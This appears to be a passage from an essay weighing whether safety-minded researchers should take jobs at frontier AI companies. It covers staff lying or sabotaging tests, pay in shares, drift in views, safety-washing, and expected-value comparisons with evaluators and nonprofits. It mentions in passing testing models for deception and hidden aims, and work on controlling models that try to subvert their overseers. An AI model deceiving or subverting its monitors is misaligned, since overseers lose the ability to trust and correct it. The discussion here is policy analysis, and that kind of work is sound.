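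A 2026 post, *OpenAI employees*, went much further and urged the company's staff to stop doing good work. A commenter objected that every contract has an unstated clause that neither side is trying to cheat the other, and that anyone who thinks the company is harmful can quit. The reply was that employees agree to do certain work for pay and don't have to adopt the chief executive's aims. Another commenter said that doing only what the job requires might be justified if the employer is bad enough, but distinguished this from planting faults in code or getting competent colleagues fired. A researcher who wants more deception tests isn't trying to damage anything, so her case is milder than any of these. But if she lies to get compute for the tests, the objection about cheating applies to her too.

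If she can justify a small lie about compute because it helps prevent mass death, other employees can justify their own lies the same way. An engineer who thinks safety tests are useless, and that faster AI will cure diseases sooner, could secretly run the tests badly. Once staff on both sides do this, nobody can rely on the results. It would also be inconsistent for her to test models for hidden aims while hiding her own. If her lead finds out, other safety staff will suffer because managers will wonder what else they are hiding. At Google DeepMind, Nanda wants decision-makers to believe his team's warnings, and one discovered lie could destroy trust built over years.

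A campaigner for a pause in AI development has criticised "sleeper agent" plans on more practical grounds. The critic had once considered placing people sympathetic to wild-animal welfare in US government agencies, where they could nudge policy when the chance came. After doing some interviews and looking at historical cases, the critic concluded that this was a bad idea. Even fairly senior people often had almost no discretion, and they were likely to absorb the organisation's values before they could use the little they had. The critic guessed that, "generously", one in ten safety-minded researchers who joined an AI company would succeed.

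If that guess is right and the other nine achieve nothing, the one who succeeds has to do more good than ten people would have done elsewhere. If half succeed, each has to do only twice as much. One reply to the critic was that many people who took well-paid jobs to donate their earnings seem to have kept their values, probably far more than 10%. But neither side had data, and the comparison is imperfect because banks don't usually ask their staff to change their minds about the causes they donate to.

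### Money, colleagues and changes of mind

Pay in shares can give an employee only a weak reason to oppose a safeguard but a very strong one to put off leaving. An employee might have $2 million in shares that vest, or become hers, evenly over four years. If a safeguard delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 1%, she loses $20,000. If she resigns after the first year, she loses $1.5 million. 80,000 Hours reports that some people find such pay hard to give up and stay longer than they think they should. An executive with a hundred times as many shares would lose $2 million from the same delay, which is one reason to worry more about the people who approve safeguards than about those who propose them.

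Some people do give up the money. Kokotajlo gave up OpenAI shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining rather than safety, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. These cases can't show how common such decisions are, because people who stay for the money rarely announce it.

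Colleagues may influence staff as much as pay does. 80,000 Hours passes on warnings that staff can change their minds because of the people around them, though it doubts that many will completely reverse their views. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a list that one researcher compiled before joining a frontier company's safety team, also says the job is likely to change people's views in ways they might not endorse now. A commenter there says that anyone who joins will give in to peer pressure to some extent, and that those who think they are immune are the most exposed. The same commenter thinks a persuasive employee will also move the company a little toward taking the risk seriously. In another discussion, somebody described a friend who had gone to work at OpenAI after careful soul-searching, quit, and within months was aghast at the concerns they had dismissed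 while working there. This is a second-hand account of one person, but it is consistent with the change in views that these sources warn about.

Public statements show that many insiders still believe in the danger. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, observed that the biggest names signed the July open letter at a much higher rate than other staff. If long service and large shareholdings reliably silenced people, the biggest names should have signed at a lower rate. However,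 the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, who also risk the least by annoying an employer.

Drift may therefore affect what people think they should do about the danger more than whether they believe in it. In Stanciuc's account, Coxon said that researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that there was sometimes perhaps "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify continuing. Someone can have good reasons for that belief, but it is also very convenient for people whose jobs depend on continuing.

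Staff may instead be learning, since they see unreleased models, failed experiments and the constraints on product teams. Better information would lead to some disagreement with outsiders. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who hold a variety of views, but refused to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his new colleagues. That seems right, because someone who decides in advance to distrust every change of mind can't learn from the job. Drift also doesn't require a job at an AI company, since Shlegeris, who doesn't work at one, worries about it in himself.

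Surveys of staff wouldn't easily separate the two explanations, because departures also change the mix of opinion. If a company hires 50 critics and 50 supporters, and 40 of the critics and 10 of the supporters leave within three years, 80% of those who remain are supporters, even if nobody has changed their mind. A better test would follow the same people from before they joined until after they left, but nobody seems to have done that. A new employee can do a small version of this test by writing down what she expects to see and what would make her quit, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

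A safety-minded researcher on a product team also depends on her employer's goodwill. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which a team of idealists gets priority for a while, then executives lose interest and its funding gradually dries up. When members complain in public, the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post that advises every engineer against joining a frontier company, argues that the remaining safety staff have little professional capital and must use it carefully to keep their positions. A researcher who needs her lead to approve her compute for next quarter has a reason to keep quiet about a launch, and she may come to see her silence as good strategy.

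### Whether safety staff make a company look better than it is

Safety-washing means using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that serious-looking safety work helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If he is right, even good research can do harm, because its reputation helps the whole company. He also thinks that safety methods can't keep up with the growing complexity of AI systems, that safety research makes products easier to sell, and that managers can reassign staff to work they never signed up for. For the last point, he cites a rumour about Google DeepMind that he says he couldn't confirm.

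In the comments, Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety, or if the companies spent less on it. Ellen answered that he would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems are for and who may use them, as engineers in other industries do. He would rather companies left "close-to-ceremonial" safety roles empty and were blunt about their recklessness. Shiller didn't think the roles were obviously ceremonial, and he argued that even people in ceremonial roles can keep track of what a company is doing, persuade colleagues over lunch to take the risk more seriously, leave a record of internal warnings, and be in place if the company's politics change.

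In February 2024, Ellen wrote that his main question was whether employees would actually blow the whistle. If some did, he had some hope that having safety researchers inside AI companies was good on balance. Public criticism from former OpenAI staff since then partly meets his condition. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that a new recruit would add much, because companies show their most sensitive work to senior staff and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance.

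Another objection to Ellen is that turning the job down doesn't stop the safety-washing. A commenter on a second copy of his post argued that the company will hire somebody less skilled and less worried, and its public relations will be only slightly less effective. Ellen, however, was thinking about a whole community, and argued that if careers advisers and AI safety organisations all stopped recommending these jobs, many people would notice that something was wrong. 80,000 Hours disagreed with him and kept listing jobs at AI companies, but in response to his complaints it removed two of the positions he had questioned and restored missing links to its cautionary article.

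How much credibility an employee lends her company depends on who she is. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* thinks companies have much cheaper ways to buy goodwill than funding research on extinction, which most people find strange. A reply points out that many of the engineers these companies want to hire care about that research. So a famous alignment researcher probably helps with recruitment, while an unknown member of a post-training team helps very little. Politicians are more likely to notice how many people work in the safety department than who they are, and each employee adds only one person to that number.

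Carlsmith is well known in this field, and he took the problem of false endorsement seriously. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He thought that nobody had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company build it yet. He also gave an argument against his own role, which was that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from models that disobey their written specification, so improving the specification may not help much.

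He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. He expected the specification to matter in ways that are hard to predict, believed his background in philosophy suited the work, and wanted to see up close how companies build these systems. He guessed that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and he didn't think his decision depended on it. He wrote that a person who joins a harmful institution should expect by default to strengthen it, but that her particular work can outweigh that. He was also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

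One reader called the post a full justification for not taking the job, and said Carlsmith had overlooked the option of working against the company, for example by promoting an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the considerations differently. The second reader is probably right, but far more people will hear that a thoughtful critic joined Anthropic than will read thousands of words about his reservations. Hubinger's short public statement probably does more to correct a false impression, because newspapers quote it and a politician can understand it. Both men spoke while employed by Anthropic or about to be, so working there doesn't rule out candour. Before he started, Carlsmith negotiated terms that a less prominent recruit might not get. He needs approval to publish about his work there, but can write freely about other topics if he makes clear that he speaks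 for himself.

### What the same person could do elsewhere

A researcher good enough for a frontier company usually has other choices. The table compares typical conditions, which vary a good deal between organisations.

| | Product-safety team | Independent research group | Evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Daily access to unreleased models and the people training them | Mostly public models | Some unreleased models, on terms the company accepts | Depends on agreements with companies or on law |
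| Freedom to publish | Employer can refuse | Usually wide | Wide, except for confidential material | Officials may need clearance |
| Compute | High, but the product comes first | Limited by grants | Limited by grants and contracts | Depends on the public budget |
| Replaceability | Many applicants, though not all share her aims | Depends on whether funding or talent is scarcer | Few people have the skills | Lower pay may deter applicants |

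Companies' biggest advantage is their access and compute, but a commenter on the list *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* recalled that some teams at Microsoft had the equivalent of about two older AI chips, less than a student could rent. According to the list, work inside a company reaches the product more directly, because outsiders have to hope that someone there reads their papers and acts on them, but most employees speed up an existing plan instead of choosing their own. Several promising lines of safety research began outside the companies, including Redwood Research's work on controlling models that may be trying to subvert their overseers.

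Independence matters most for an evaluator, who may have to say publicly that a company shouldn't have released a model. Moving from an evaluator to a company is also easier than moving the other way. 80,000 Hours warns that evaluators and governments may distrust a candidate who has worked for a frontier company, especially one who still holds its shares.

Replaceability also applies to jobs outside the companies. A commenter on the list argued in early 2025 that AI safety funding was so scarce that someone who turned down a company job and took a grant would often displace another researcher. The company might then hire someone less worried about catastrophic risk, and the outside field might not grow. The argument is weaker for people with rare skills and in years when more funding is available.

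Two invented examples, each covering two years of work, show how these differences can determine whether the strategy is worthwhile. Both measure value in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the good that an average outside safety researcher does in a year.

The first is an engineer who has spent ten years making large online services fast and reliable. A company's safeguards team has a promising monitor for dangerous agents but nobody to build it into the product. She has a 30% chance of getting it installed a year earlier, and that extra year is worth ten researcher-years, so her expected contribution is three researcher-years. Her ordinary work speeds up AI a little, which subtracts 0.5. A nonprofit would also hire her, but its next candidate is nearly as good, so she would add only 0.6 there over the two years.

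3 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.9

She should take the company job. This conclusion depends heavily on a guess about the value of the extra year of protection, but it holds as long as that year is worth more than about 3.7 researcher-years.

The second is a researcher who designs tests for deceptive models. She has an offer from a post-training team where many people already worry about deception, and another from a small evaluator that would otherwise leave the post empty. On the post-training team, she too has a 30% chance of getting a useful monitor installed early, but her colleagues would install it a month later without her. A month of the same protection is worth about 0.83 researcher-years, so her expected contribution is 0.25 researcher-years, and her ordinary work again subtracts 0.5. At the evaluator, she would do one and a half times as much good as an average researcher, or three researcher-years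 in two years.

0.25 − 0.5 − 3 = −3.25

She should go to the evaluator. On these numbers, the company job would do slightly more harm than good even if the evaluator could easily have found someone as good. The two women are equally likely to get a monitor installed, and the company could be the same size in both cases. The engineer does more good inside the company because nobody else was about to do the work and the nonprofit didn't particularly need her.
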